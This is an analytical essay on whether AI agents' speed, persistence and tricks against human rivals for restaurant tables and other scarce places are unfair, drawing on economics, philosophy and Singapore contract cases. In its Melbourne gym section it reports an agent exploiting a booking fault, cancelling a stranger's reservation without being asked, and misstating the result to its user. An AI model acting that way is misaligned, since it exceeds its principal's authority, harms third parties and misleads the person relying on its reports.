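# Which Advantages of AI Agents over Human Competitors Count as Unfair

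## How AI agents compete with people for scarce places and bargains

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions, such as browsing, booking, buying or negotiating, to reach a goal that a person has set. Since the autumn of 2026, millions of people have had one on their phones, and some use it to get things that other people want too. A New York Times reporter tested this in October 2026, in an article that The Indian Express reprinted. Sun Moon Studio, a restaurant in Oakland, California, has a Michelin star and only twelve seats, and whenever the reporter had tried to book there by hand, someone else had immediately taken every slot. The reporter told two agents, Meta's Muse and OpenAI's dots, that competition for the tables was fierce and that they could book whatever came free. Both failed repeatedly, but dots later reported that it had reached the confirmation screen for a table in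 late November.

Anyone else who wanted that table went without. Whether they have grounds for complaint depends on some distinctions. An agent's principal is the person or organisation it acts for, here the reporter. The host is whoever runs the sale, queue, auction or contest and sets its rules, here the restaurant together with its booking site. A rival is another person who wants the same scarce thing and loses if the principal gets it. An allocation rule, such as a queue, lottery, auction or waiting list, determines who gets the thing. A site that releases its tables at noon to whoever clicks first is using first come, first served. Many hosts add posted rules, which are openly stated limits such as six tickets per person.

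A chatbot can suggest a restaurant, but an agent can also book one, using its own computer and web browser. Banyan Hill's investor newsletter, *Chart of the Week*, explains that Muse works on a virtual computer in one of Meta's data centres, where it opens web pages, clicks buttons and fills in forms. It can therefore keep working after the user has closed the app. RTTNews' *Meta Launches Personal AI Agent Muse In UK* (2026) reports that Muse notifies the user when there is important news or it needs approval, which the user must give before a purchase.

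Programs that book and bid are old. Ticket bots buy seats the moment a sale opens, and auction snipers bid in the last seconds of an online auction. Bots have also booked restaurant tables for years. McCue (2014), in *Can't secure a reservation to a hot restaurant?*, introduced readers to a Silicon Valley software entrepreneur and the idea of getting a table by algorithm. Ten years later, The Week's *It's not your imagination — restaurant reservations are becoming harder to get* described bots that checked a booking app ten or even a hundred times a second, day and night. AI agents let more people use this method. People used to have to write such a program or pay a service that had written one, but the reporter in October only had to type a request in plain English.

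### Two groups of advantages

Dots got the table because it could keep looking. *The Coasean Singularity?*, an economic analysis of markets with AI agents by Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues, points out that agents can keep trying after repeated failures at a much lower marginal cost (the cost of one more try) than people can, and can keep watch for longer. Refreshing a booking page all evening takes up a person's whole evening but uses only a little of an agent's computing time. An agent can also ask many sellers for quotes at once, where a person would call three or four and stop.

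The first group of advantages consists of speed, persistence, constant monitoring and parallel working. In each case, the agent does something that any rival is also allowed to do, such as looking at a page or sending an enquiry, but does it sooner, for longer, or many times over.

In late summer 2026, *Wait, Are Any of These AI Restaurant Reservation Apps Even Legal?* (Jackson, 2026) reported that the booking platform Resy had banned an entrepreneur whose agent looked for a table at 4 Charles Prime Rib, a Manhattan steakhouse, "hundreds of times every hour of the day". According to ynet's *מתווכחים על ארוחה שאף אחד מהם לא טעם*, the agent, a product called Instinct, sent Resy about 200 requests an hour and also checked availability every 0.4 seconds when new tables were released. That is fast for a diner, though slow compared with older bots. The man learned of the ban only when he tried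 to book a different restaurant for a meal with his parents. Resy later restored his account but made clear that it does not let outside bots use its system.

People competing with agents mostly see only the result. In *AI Is Quickly Driving Restaurant Managers Bonkers, On Multiple Fronts*, Barmann (2026) described trying to book a table at Julius' Castle in San Francisco at noon, the moment the restaurant released its reservations on OpenTable. Every slot Barmann clicked on was already taken, and the whole month was gone within about 90 seconds. Barmann found it hard to believe that people had done all of this by clicking and typing. Agents may have been involved, but the speed of the sell-out is weak evidence of that, because a few hundred diners waiting for noon could fill a small restaurant's calendar just as quickly, and someone trying to book has no way to tell the difference.

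Bargains are a little different because there may be no rival. In the October test, the reporter also asked both agents to find good tyres and get a nearby shop to match the lowest price online. They found a set for $80 less than the shop charged and filled in the form on its website, and the shop agreed. If anyone lost, it was the shop, which could have refused. The reporter's job search on behalf of a former nanny is closer to the restaurant case. Muse answered eight advertisements while the reporter was loading groceries into a car, and two families replied within an hour. Other nannies presumably wanted those jobs and were slower to apply.

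The second group of advantages comes from deception, false identities and exploiting system errors. A false identity is an account, name or other credential that makes one principal look like someone else, or like several people. A system error is a fault in the host's software, such as one that releases a place before the sale has opened. An agent that tries everything may well find such a fault. These methods, such as lying to a restaurant manager, would be open to objection even if a person used them slowly and by hand.

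Barmann reports that Ashwin Deshmukh, co-owner of the Manhattan bistro Jean's, says the restaurant gets emails, which he believes are AI-written, asking to change a table for six "because someone is dying". Some of the senders may have been telling the truth, and others may have invented the lie themselves and used AI only for the wording. But writing a moving letter used to take some effort, which must have deterred a few people. Older bots went further in deceiving restaurants. According to The Week, they usually booked in someone else's name and tended to use bogus card numbers, so that the restaurant could not collect a cancellation fee.

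The two groups of advantages overlap in practice, although some people hold roughly that the first is fair and the second unfair. Resy's *What Restaurant Operators Wish You Knew About Reservation Fraud* mentions that some businesses limit how many reservations one account can make in a week. An agent that exceeds this limit by working in parallel has to look like several customers, which requires false identities. The Instinct agent, as far as anyone has reported, did not lie to Resy. It only sent requests too often, by a method that Resy does not allow.

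### Four senses of "unfair"

People disagree about agents partly because they can mean quite different things when they call an agent's success unfair.

People who call an agent's advantage unfair may mean that it broke a posted rule. This complaint is the easiest to check, by comparing the host's terms with what the agent did. It also makes fairness depend on the host, since the same request can be allowed on one site and prohibited on another. OpenTable partners with Meta on Muse, while Resy blocks outside bots and United Airlines is restricting agents from booking its flights.

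Or they may mean that the agent defeated the purpose of a rule, whether or not it broke the wording. Suppose a restaurant releases its tables at noon to whoever asks first, because it wants them to go to the people who care most about eating there. Being at the keyboard at noon is a rough sign of caring, but a request that software sends while its principal is asleep is hardly evidence that the principal cares. The restaurant may also use first come, first served just because it is simple. Hosts seldom write down what their rules are for, so this complaint is harder to settle than the one about posted rules.

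Nearly every restaurant must want to fill its seats with people who turn up. Amanda Signorelli, co-owner of the Golden Steer in New York, says in Barmann's article that AI bookings are the most likely to be cancelled and the most prone to errors, such as a table for five when the party is two. That is one owner's experience, but Resy has figures for the older trade in reservations, in which bots and brokers fail to show up four times as often as its users in general and cancel within the last 24 hours twice as often. Those figures may not apply to AI agents, because brokers book tables in the hope of reselling them, while a diner who sends an agent to book one dinner has a much better reason to come.

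A third complaint is that the principal has something others cannot get. Muse is free for most everyday tasks, while dots cost $100 a month at the time of the October test, and Jackson thinks that anyone who wants an agent to search as hard as the one at 4 Charles Prime Rib will probably need a premium subscription. The Oakland table is thin support for the idea that money wins. The paid agent did get it, yet the reporter judged the free one more capable overall. Nor did unequal access begin with agents. The Week noted that Resy, which American Express owns, kept certain tables for holders of a Platinum card that then cost $695 a year. Somebody who objects to agents on this ground ought to object to the card as well. (Many people do.)

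Finally, the complaint may be that the agent wronged a particular rival. Losing a place doesn't by itself mean a rival was wronged, because any rule for sharing out twelve seats leaves people without one. When a famous pizza maker announced a single night at a San Francisco restaurant, one would-be guest had a table for two in the checkout and saw everything disappear within two seconds. That guest was unlucky if other people were quicker, but would have a grievance against a particular person if that person had got the table by lying to the restaurant. An agent that makes the plea about the dying relative could wrong a rival in this way, since a manager who believes it may have to turn another party away.

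An advantage can be unfair in one of these four senses but not in another. The investor who used the Instinct agent broke Resy's rule, but ynet reports that his account was blocked and he got no table, so it is hard to name a rival who lost one to him. Platinum card holders broke no rule, since the host itself gave them priority, but most diners still lacked that priority.

The main views about AI agents rest on different senses of "unfair". People who object only to dishonest or rule-breaking methods are thinking of posted rules and wronged rivals. Others judge agents by what a queue is for, and would call some honest agents unfair. The method hardly matters to people who worry about who can afford an agent. Others think the host should decide what is fair, so for them the posted rule settles nearly every case.

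The four senses don't yet account for scale, meaning the number of agents, or of actions by agents, using the same tactic at once. One agent that watches a twelve-seat restaurant's booking page takes one table and barely reduces other diners' chances. A thousand agents, each doing the same thing, leave those diners almost no chance. How much scale matters at present depends on how many people use agents to book and buy.

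### How much people use agents to book and buy

Muse came out in the United States on 8 September 2026. It passed 10 million American downloads within 40 days, according to an estimate by the analytics firm Sensor Tower reported in EconoTimes' *Meta’s Muse Reaches Estimated 10.2 Million U.S. Downloads* (2026). Only 30% of the people who downloaded it were still using it after a week. A few weeks after the launch, The Information's *Meta’s Muse Tops 3 Million Weekly Users* reported, based on Meta's internal data, that more than 3 million people gave the agent at least one instruction a week.

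On 21 October Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, told investors that about a quarter of Muse's 10 million users were using it on a typical day. According to Meta figures reported by Banyan Hill, more than a quarter of weekly users had shopped with it, and engaged shoppers spent over $200 a purchase on average. The figures do not measure how much of this shopping was for anything scarce.

Companies that receive orders from agents have seen far less. In the week of Halloween, agents placed 500 Uber Eats orders and booked four rides, according to Engadget's *United is restricting AI agents from booking flights*. Uber's finance chief, Balaji Krishnamurthy, disclosed the count on the company's third-quarter results call, Expansión's *¿Una IA puede pedir un Uber por ti?* (2026) reports. Uber handled 320 million trips and deliveries that week, so agents accounted for about one in 635,000.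 The delivery company DoorDash has had only a few hundred agent orders, according to etailment's *Uber Eats* (2026).

The Uber count may be somewhat low, because an agent that works through the ordinary website can look much like a customer. Even if the true number were a hundred times higher, the share would still be tiny. But rides are a poor guide to restaurant tables. According to company figures reported in etailment, booking a ride in Uber's app takes 50 seconds on average and reordering a favourite dish takes 90, so an agent saves its user almost no time. A person who misses one car can also usually get another. People have much stronger reasons to send an agent when they would otherwise have to watch a page for weeks and would probably still miss out.

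The use of AI to find and book restaurants seems to be growing, but the available figures don't show how common it is. OpenTable (2026) announced in August that its connections with AI services such as ChatGPT and Gemini had brought in 17 times as many seated diners as a year earlier. It did not give the starting number, and the total may well include people who found a restaurant through a chatbot and then booked it themselves. In an OpenTable survey that ynet cites, about 44% of Americans said they planned to use AI more in 2026 to find restaurants and book tables, but such plans are weak evidence of what people will do.

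Meta launched Muse in Britain on 24 November, and within the week restaurateurs there were complaining of automated requests by telephone and online. Business Quarter's *AI agents complicate restaurant booking operations* (2026) notes that nobody has published comprehensive figures on the disruption. The Insider's *Британские рестораны возвращаются к бронированию по телефону из-за ИИ-агентов*, which summarises a Guardian report, describes restaurants going back to telephone bookings. At one of them, Bouchon Racine in London, the co-owner Dave Strauss answers the calls himself from eleven every morning. Sources at Resy told the Guardian that they were having to block many accounts whose bots were booking tables at one New York restaurant, 4 Charles Prime Rib.

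## The view that only dishonest or rule-breaking methods are unfair

A diner who loses a table to an agent may be annoyed, but on the simplest view has no real complaint unless the agent lied or broke a posted rule to get it. People who hold this view object to false names and invented deathbeds, but do not mind that agents are fast and never sleep. Their argument goes roughly like this:

1. Before a host gives out a scarce place, no rival has a claim to the place itself. Each has a claim only to an honest procedure.
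2. A procedure is honest if nobody lies, breaks a posted rule or takes away what the procedure has already given someone else.
3. In an honest procedure, people may try to beat one another by being better at whatever it rewards.
4. Under first come, first served, being faster or more patient is a way of being better.
5. People may use a tool, or send someone else, to be fast and patient for them.

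If all five premises are true, an agent that gets a table by speed and patience alone has treated nobody unfairly.

### How well the premises hold up

Rivals for a restaurant table almost certainly have no claim to the table itself, since any rule leaves some diners without one. The premise is weaker for things that people need. A patient in severe pain may well have a claim to a doctor's appointment ahead of someone with a mild rash, even if everyone in the queue has been honest. People can also gain a claim while they wait. The person at the top of a waiting list has a right to be first in line for any place that comes free, but no right to a place if none does.

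Premise 2 groups lying with rule-breaking, but lying is wrong even when no rule forbids it. In *Ethics for Adversaries*, the Harvard ethicist Arthur Applbaum examined the defences that professionals and public officials offer for harming people in their work, such as that the rules of the game allow it or that everyone consented. He concluded that institutions and roles ordinarily cannot make it permissible to do what would otherwise be wrong. If he is right, lying to a restaurant manager does not become fair because a booking site's terms don't forbid it. An agent that merely keeps asking for a table does not need the terms to permit this, because asking is not otherwise wrong.

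Competition needs some defence too, since it lets people treat each other in ways that would elsewhere seem antisocial. In *An Adversarial Ethic for Business*, the philosopher Joseph Heath (2007) gives the example of a running race. If someone gathers people at random and offers a prize to the fastest, the person with the most natural ability will usually win. If the organiser announces the race well in advance, the less gifted will train, so the gifted have to train too. When everyone trains equally, the same person still wins, and they have all given up hours a day. Heath thinks competition is worth having if outsiders gain more than the competitors lose. For example, spectators see better running, and shoppers pay less when shops undercut each other.

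Heath's argument allows people to try to beat one another, but it gives less support to the view that a method is fair simply because it makes a competitor better. Steroids also make runners better, and as with training, once one runner takes them the rest have to follow. Heath distinguishes the two by their effects on athletes' health, which training usually improves and steroids damage. On this account, no competitive strategy is right or wrong in itself, and rules keep competition healthy whatever the competitors intend.

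By that standard, agents' speed at noon looks rather pointless. A restaurant that already fills its tables in 90 seconds gains nothing if they fill in two seconds, and if every diner had an agent, most would still not get a table. Constant watching does a little more good, since an agent may book a table that someone cancels at five o'clock and that would otherwise stay empty. But a pointless competition can still be fair if nobody cheats.

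Runners choose to race, and Sinnicks (2022), in *On the Analogy Between Business and Sport*, objects to Heath's comparison of business to sport partly because harms that people risk voluntarily differ from harms that they risk involuntarily. Diners who open a booking page at noon know that they are competing with other diners, but few of them agreed to compete with software. However, they never agreed to compete with hotel concierges either, and most people tolerate that.

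The remaining premise concerns tools and helpers. Someone who may ask a friend to keep phoning a restaurant may presumably ask a program to do it. But someone who uses an agent and benefits from its persistence can hardly deny responsibility when it gets a place by other means, as one agent did in Melbourne.

### The Melbourne gym incident

Andrew Bird, who works for an Australian company that sells AI products, found it a chore to book his gym's crowded morning classes. According to a BBC report carried in SigmaLive's *AI agent hacks gym to secure pilates class spot*, he gave the job to Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 through OpenClaw, a program that lets an AI model carry out tasks. The AI Incident Database's *Andrew Bird* entry dates the incident to 30 April 2026, while PBS's *AI agents are hacking systems without any input from humans* puts it in August, when ABC News in Australia made it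 public.

An honest agent could have watched the booking page until the gym opened a class, then been the first to request a place. Bird's agent instead found a fault within minutes that let it book classes further ahead than the gym allowed, NDTV reports. The gym's website showed members the limit, but the underlying software did not enforce it, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Assistant Hacked Gym Booking System, Deleted Stranger's Reservation*. Reports differ on how far ahead the agent could book (NDTV gives both "months" and "several weeks") and on whether it did so. According to the official summary of the case, a notice from the Australian Signals Directorate, the government's cyber-security agency (ASD, 2026), the agent reserved the classes. Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI agent tasked with booking a gym class hacks system* reports that it only offered Bird the option.

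Bird was also fourth on the waiting list for a class later that week, and he asked whether the agent could move him up (to the top, according to NDTV). The agent found that the software did not check who was cancelling a booking. It tested this by cancelling the booking of the member who was first on the list, then told Bird that he had moved from fourth to third. IBTimes UK reports that Bird got first place, and Tom's Hardware reports that the other member lost a place in the class itself. Neither account fits the agent's message that Bird had moved up one place on the waiting list.

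Bird asked the agent to put the other member back, but it could not. That person would have had to rejoin at the end of the list. Men's Fitness reports that the agent then drafted an email to tell the software supplier about the fault, and Bird approved the email before it went out.

Bird had asked for a class and then for a better position on the waiting list. He had not asked the agent to book outside the window or to remove anyone, and ASD notes that he did not explicitly approve the removal. The agency calls this "specification gaming", meaning that an agent finds a shortcut that technically achieves the goal but conflicts with what the user intended. Still, nobody moves up a waiting list unless someone ahead leaves it or drops back. Bird may have hoped that the gym could give him priority, but that would have moved another member down the list.

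Nearly all of this comes from Bird himself. Information Age reports considerable public scepticism because of what his employer sells. Bird has since deleted his blog post and turned down a BBC interview. The software company told the ABC only that it does not discuss specific security matters. Some details may well be wrong, but the case is still a good test of the argument from honest procedure.

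People who accept that argument could object at different points. If only lying is unfair, the early booking was fine, because the agent told nobody anything false. It is unclear whether even the removal was unfair, since cancelling a booking perhaps implies that it is one's own, but the software did not require the agent to confirm this. Someone who goes by posted rules would object sooner, at the early booking, because the agent ignored a limit shown on the website. That person may find it harder to object to the removal, because a gym is unlikely to have posted a rule against cancelling strangers' places. If whatever the software accepts is permitted, nothing unfair happened, which is a good reason to reject that version of the view.

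The removal is unfair because the agent took away something the gym had already given to someone else. Heath makes a similar point with the 1994 attack on the figure skater Nancy Kerrigan by people around her rival Tonya Harding. Practising is a legitimate way to beat a rival, and injuring her is not, because the contest is meant to show who skates best. The agent moved Bird up the list by removing the member in first place, not by being quicker or more patient than that member.

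### Buyers who know that a price is wrong

The early booking is a harder case than the removal, because nobody in particular lost a place and the agent only took what the gym's software was offering by mistake. Courts have had to decide in disputes over wrong prices whether people may accept something offered by mistake.

One of these led to the Singapore Court of Appeal's *Chwee Kin Keong and Others v Digilandmall.com Pte Ltd* (2005). An online shop sold a laser printer for 3,854 Singapore dollars. In January 2003 an employee of a related company accidentally changed the price to $66 while working on a training template, and the shop's staff did not notice for five days. By then 784 people had ordered 4,086 printers. Six buyers who knew each other had ordered about 1,600 of them in the small hours of one morning, and they sued when the shop refused to deliver.

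The first buyer had heard about the offer from a friend, who said in an online chat that he thought the price was wrong. When the buyer was asked how many he meant to get, he answered "as many as I can!" Others looked up the normal price before ordering. One of them claimed that he was thinking only about his profit, but the trial judge pointed out that he could not work out his profit without seeing how absurd the price was.

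The buyers lost because, the court reasoned, a person who knows that an offer is not what the other side means cannot claim that the two of them agreed. The contract is void, as if nobody had ever made it, only if the buyer actually knew of the mistake. Showing that a reasonable person would have known is not enough, but judges can infer knowledge from the circumstances, and they treat someone who deliberately ignores the obvious as knowing. If the buyer didn't know but should have, a Singapore court can still set the contract aside when the buyer also behaved unconscionably.

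These buyers didn't lie to the shop, and they offered to pay the posted price. Anyone who thinks that only lying and rule-breaking are unfair must therefore either side with them or widen "dishonest" to include accepting an offer one knows is a mistake. Widening it seems better, because the buyers relied on the shop's words while knowing that the shop did not mean them, which is close enough to deceit. The philosopher Alan Wertheimer went further and argued that one person can take unfair advantage of another even in a deal that both agree to and gain from. For some such deals, he judged fairness by the price in a competitive market. By that measure, a $66 printer is suspect whether or not the buyer knew the price was a mistake, but so are many ordinary bargains.

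### Two programs and a price 250 times too high

In *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020), a Singapore Court of Appeal case, no person chose or accepted the price of the disputed trades. Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange, and its own trading program supplied most of the offers. On 13 April 2017, Quoine changed some passwords but forgot to update the program, which lost access to outside prices and stopped posting new offers. Over six days, the old offers ran down. Quoine's system then calculated that two customers who had borrowed ether, a cryptocurrency, might not be able to repay it, and automatically bought ether for them at the best price available.

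By then the best price came from a program run by B2C2, a trading firm. Its designer, Maxime Boonen, had set a fallback price of 10 bitcoin per ether for when the program had too few other offers to calculate a price. The market price was about 0.04 bitcoin. B2C2 received about 3,092 bitcoin in 13 trades for ether worth roughly 12 bitcoin. Quoine cancelled the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued.

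Four of the five judges held that Quoine had broken its contract with B2C2. In their view, the customers were mistaken about how the exchange would work, not about the terms of the trades. They relied on *Smith v Hughes*, an English case of 1871 in which a farmer sold new oats to a racehorse trainer who wanted old ones. The farmer did not have to correct the trainer's belief that the oats were old. The sale would have been in doubt only if the farmer had known that the trainer thought he was being promised old oats. Under the same rule, an AI agent could buy tyres cheaply from a shop that has misjudged the market, but not from a shop that has left a digit off the price.

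The majority also considered what B2C2 had known. Its program was deterministic, meaning that the same input always produced the same output, so they looked at the state of mind of Boonen, who wrote it. They asked whether he had set the price knowing, or having reason to know, that only someone making a mistake would ever accept it, and whether he was trying to profit from that mistake. The trial judge had found that Boonen was not trying to do so, and that he had chosen the price mainly to keep the program running and to protect B2C2 if something unexpected happened.

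Jonathan Mance, the dissenting judge, thought it artificial to ask what Boonen had foreseen when he wrote the program. Mance would have asked what any reasonable trader would have thought on learning what had happened. That was easy to answer, because Boonen had emailed Quoine the next morning about a "Major Quoine database breakdown". "Computers are outworkers, not overlords," Mance wrote, and people who use them have not agreed to be bound by every obvious malfunction. The majority replied that the parties had chosen to trade through programs and had not bargained for a chance to review the results.

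### Whose knowledge counts when the agent finds the error

Boonen's program could do only what he had written, so the majority could look to his state of mind. An AI agent is not limited in this way. The people who built Claude and OpenClaw presumably knew nothing about the gym's software, and Bird learned of the fault only when the agent reported it. The trial judge in *Quoine* expected the law to develop for a computer that "could therefore be said to have a mind of its own". *Non-Deterministic Artificial Intelligence Systems and the Future of the Law* examines whose mental state matters when no person was involved in making the contract.

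If only people's knowledge counts, then often nobody knew, and a principal could keep what an agent took for him even though he could not knowingly have taken it himself. Criminal law has a similar gap. IBTimes UK lists three Australian computer offences that might cover the gym incident, and each requires proof that the person knew the access or change was unauthorised. If anything had that knowledge, it was the program and not a person. Counting only people's knowledge also rewards principals for not asking how their agents succeed, although a court could find that some of them deliberately ignored the obvious.

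What a principal learns after starting an agent can also count. In *Quoine* the majority counted anything that the programmer, or the person running the program, learned before the contract was made. By the time Bird asked about the waiting list, the agent had told him that it could get past the gym's booking window. He had some reason to expect another shortcut, but little reason to expect the removal of a stranger. If he kept any of the early bookings after that first message, he did so knowing that the gym did not allow them.

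A court could also treat the principal as knowing what its agent found out. The Singapore Court of Appeal did this in the printer case, where a man woke his brother at about three in the morning and the brother told him to order some printers, without saying how many. The man ordered 330, and the court attributed his knowledge to his brother. An agent sent to book a class is in much the same position as the man who placed the orders. It is debatable whether a program knows anything, but the gym agent's report that the software made no checks on cancelling "other people's reservations" is at least as explicit as the chat messages in the printer case.

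Mance's test avoids the problem because it does not depend on what anyone knew at the time of the trade. It also separates blame from the right to keep a gain. Mance thought that failing to return an obviously mistaken benefit can be as unconscionable as helping to bring it about. This seems the fairest way to treat agents. A principal who had no idea what the agent was doing may deserve no blame, but should still give the gain back once the error is plain. Unlike bitcoin, a place on a list may be impossible to return, as Bird found after trying.

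Such a test creates uncertainty. Kwek (2005) notes in *Law, Fairness and Economics* that holding people to their contracts preserves commercial certainty, and that arguments from fairness upset it. A shop that could cancel any sale it regretted would be no use to its customers. But a sale at 250 times the market rate is very different from one that a party merely regrets.

### When nobody foresaw the tactic

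The main objection to this view is that hosts can ban only the tactics they have thought of. If fairness means honesty and obedience to the rules, the first person to use an honest tactic that no rule forbids has done nothing unfair, however badly it spoils things for everyone else. Under this view, an athlete who takes a new drug before anyone has banned it is competing fairly.

Part of the objection can be answered. The gym needed no rule against deleting other members, because taking what someone else already has is wrong everywhere. So is accepting an offer known to be a slip, as the printer case shows. In *Quoine*, Mance agreed with the suggestion that the exchange could have dealt with such errors in its conditions of business, but pointed out that the same could be said of many situations in which the law gives relief. Heath's later work would extend the point to faults in general.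 According to a review of his book *Morality, Competition, and the Firm* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, he locates the wrong in business in exploiting the market's imperfections, not in seeking profit. A hole in booking software is much the same kind of imperfection.

The remaining case is an honest tactic that exploits no fault. A defender of the view can reply that the host can post a new rule at any time, and that until then people are entitled to know what is allowed. This answer is reasonable when new tactics are rare and spread slowly, because the host notices and changes the rule after only a few people have used the tactic to get tables they might not otherwise have had.

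Agents leave the host less time to fix gaps. Niusha Shafiabady, an IT professor at the Australian Catholic University, told Information Age that the AI found the gym's existing vulnerability faster than a person would have. In *AI Genie in the Wild*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) expects AIs to find and exploit any vulnerability. Both were talking about faults in software, but an agent that keeps trying things will presumably find gaps in a host's rules as well. According to Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy*, agents improvise the means of reaching the goals people set. The principal may therefore never learn that there was a gap.

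Suppose a restaurant releases its tables at noon and has posted no rule about software. A fraction of a second after noon, an AI agent requests a table, truthfully and in its principal's own name. The agent has not lied, broken a rule, exploited a fault or taken anything that someone else already had. Someone who still thinks this is unfair has to explain what the restaurant was trying to achieve by making people ask at noon.

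## The view that an advantage is unfair when it defeats the purpose of the rule

For people who judge fairness by a rule's purpose, even an honest request by an AI agent can be unfair. A restaurant with twelve seats and hundreds of would-be guests could raise its prices until only twelve people still wanted to come, but most restaurants would rather not. Releasing the tables at noon instead selects diners partly by their willingness to spend time, because they have to remember the date, keep noon free and sit refreshing a page. Someone who uses an agent gets the same table without doing any of this.

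### Waiting as a price

For half a century, economists have treated waiting as a kind of price. Early accounts include Nichols, Smolensky and Tideman (1971) and Barzel's *A Theory of Rationing by Waiting* (1974). When a seller charges less than people would pay, more people want the good than can get it, and the queue grows until enough of them give up. In Alderman's *Allocation of goods through non-price mechanisms* (1987), a model of markets with rigid prices, waiting time brings demand into line with supply much as a flexible price would. Course notes from Clemson University (2005) describe standing in line as a way for people to work for a good.

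Suppose a dinner is worth $60 more to Ana than the restaurant charges, and she values her time at $20 an hour. She will wait up to three hours for it. The same dinner is worth $90 more than its price to Ben, but he values his time at $60 an hour, so he will wait only an hour and a half. If it takes two hours to get a table, Ana eats and Ben doesn't, although he would have paid more. The longest wait a person will accept is the value of the thing to them above its price, divided by the value of an hour of their time. A queue therefore favours people who want something badly and people who place a low value on their time, and the host cannot tell which reason explains a person's wait.

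If everyone has an agent that costs a few cents an hour to run, Ben will be willing to have his agent wait for weeks. So will Carl, who would get a dollar's worth of pleasure from the dinner and would never have kept noon free for it. When waiting costs so little, almost any benefit justifies a very long wait, so the wait no longer separates Carl from Ana.

### What queues are for

Sorting people by keenness is only one possible reason for a queue. In *Queues in Law*, the law professors Ronen Perry and Tal Zarsky find the rule of first come, first served throughout American law, from an 1860 act on telegraph messages to the fund that paid victims of the Deepwater Horizon oil spill. They conclude that no consistent set of justifications covers all these uses. If they are right, whether agents defeat the purpose of a queue depends on the particular queue.

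*First Come, First Served?* (2020) is a careful moral defence of queues, but John and Millum begin by denying that waiting gives anyone a right to anything. A shopper with two items who pushes in front of your full trolley wrongs you. If the same shopper uses the express checkout, you have no complaint, although in both cases somebody who arrived later gets served first. Similarly, if a government has a small stock of a flu drug and has not yet decided who should get it, frightened people who start queueing outside the building don't oblige the government to serve them in that order.

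They argue that pushing in is wrong because it breaks a duty of fair play, which they take from John Rawls. Under this duty, when people accept limits on their freedom in a scheme that benefits everyone, others who share the benefit should accept the same limits. At a ticket machine, everybody holds back from rushing to the front, and someone who pushes in gains from that restraint without showing any.

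An agent asking for a table at noon probably does not profit from other diners' restraint, since each of them is clicking as fast as possible. The duty would apply more clearly if most diners could use agents but chose not to, perhaps because the restaurant had asked them not to. The few who used agents anyway would then profit from the others' restraint. John and Millum add that pushing in wrongs the others even when it fails. If so, a diner whose agent got him banned before he got a table could still have wronged the people he was trying to beat.

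John and Millum also explain why a host might choose a queue to begin with:

- It is quick, because the host can start handing out places without first finding out who wants them.
- It can share out waiting equally. If ten patients need a kidney, and one new patient and one new kidney arrive each day, serving them in order makes every newcomer wait ten days.
- It can give everyone the same chance, as far as the host can tell, when nothing about the people predicts who will arrive first.
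- Effort can indicate how much someone will benefit, since the keenest football fans are the likeliest to camp outside the box office. Here they draw on Perry and Zarsky, and warn that the indication is poor if some people can reach the queue more easily than others.

Agents do no harm to the first of these aims, and may even fill tables faster, but they almost completely defeat the last. Equal waiting matters less for these tables than for a kidney, because most diners who miss out will never get that table, however long they wait. *Lotteries, Queues, and Bottlenecks* (2024) makes this distinction and argues that when there isn't enough for everyone, a host can still fairly share the chance of getting something, preferably by lottery. So for scarce tables, much depends on how agents change people's chances.

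A queue can also show that people have equal standing. In *What Money Can't Buy* (2012), the philosopher Michael Sandel objected to companies that hire people to stand in line for others, such as for seats at congressional hearings. He thought this was unfair to people who can't pay, and that it degraded something that is supposed to belong to the public. His second objection seems stronger for a town's swimming lessons than for a steakhouse, which is a commercial business. A hired stand-in does at least give up some hours and can only be in one line at a time, whereas nobody gives up any hours when an agent waits.

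### Ten places and forty seekers

Suppose forty people compete for ten places, so that each has a 25% chance on average. Eight of them get agents, and an agent always beats a person. Those eight take eight places, which leaves thirty-two people competing for two, an average chance of 6.25%. The average over all forty is still 25%, because there are still ten places, but people without agents have lost three-quarters of their chance.

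| People with agents | Chance with an agent | Chance without one |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 25% |
| 8 | 100% | 6.25% |
| 20 | 50% | 0% |
| 40 | 25% | – |

At every stage, each person without an agent has a reason to get one. The ninth person to get one raises their chance from 6.25% to 100%, and even the last raises theirs from zero to 25%. When all forty have one, they are back at the average chance they started with, but they have forty agents to pay for.

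The agents still change who is likely to get a place. The original 25% was an average that hid differences in keenness. Suppose twenty of the forty cared enough to be at the keyboard early and had a 40% chance each, while the other twenty remembered late and had a 10% chance each. On average, the keen would get eight places and the rest two. When all forty use agents, everyone has a 25% chance if connection speeds are spread at random. The keen have then lost 15 percentage points and the others have gained 15, so a restaurant that wanted the keenest guests gets a random selection instead.

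The order now depends on whose connection is fastest, and that may not stay random for long. If the same ten people have the fastest connections every week, they get the places every week and the other thirty get none, even though the average chance is still 25%. John and Millum make this point about a rule that serves people in alphabetical order, which might look fair when a host who doesn't know the names uses it once, but which will always put Andrea ahead of Bathsheba. They accept that a queue could in principle avoid this problem, and imagine a hospital where sensors put patients in line the instant they decide to call a nurse, with the same delay for everyone. Equally fast agents would come close to that. But if they all asked at exactly noon, chance would decide the order, and the restaurant could just as well hold a lottery.

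The example is simplified, since in real sales a person sometimes beats an agent, and agents sometimes fail, as both agents did at first in Oakland. It still shows that giving everyone an agent can restore equal chances without restoring what the host could learn about its guests from the queue.

### Effort that nobody wrote into the rule

Hosts write rules for people, who get bored, need sleep, forget dates and can look at only so many pages at once. The rules work partly because of these limits, though hosts rarely decide that effort should matter and don't think to write the limits down.

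The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Levels of Friction*, calls a nuisance of this kind "load bearing" when a system would stop working without it. He thinks nuisances are bad by default, but some ration scarce things. Others act as a signal, as when a handwritten thank-you note is worth having because somebody took the time to write it. Still others protect generous offers from people who would exploit them ruthlessly. A shop can mostly assume that a customer who asks for a refund has a real complaint, because asking is annoying. Its posted rule may mention only a receipt and a thirty-day limit, but the shop also relies on that annoyance to limit requests, and it loses this protection if an agent asks for a refund on everything its principal buys.

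*Desirable Inefficiency*, by Ohm and Frankle, makes the same point about privacy. It builds on the legal scholar Harry Surden's observation that walls and fences protect people's privacy more than statutes do. Nobody needed a law against looking over a high fence until drones carried cameras. Ohm and Frankle suggest deliberately restoring the lost difficulty and adjusting it until it resembles the old one. An iPhone already does something like this to people who guess at its passcode. The first four wrong guesses bring no delay, but the sixth brings a delay of five minutes and the ninth a delay of an hour, which hinders a thief a lot while hardly affecting a forgetful owner.

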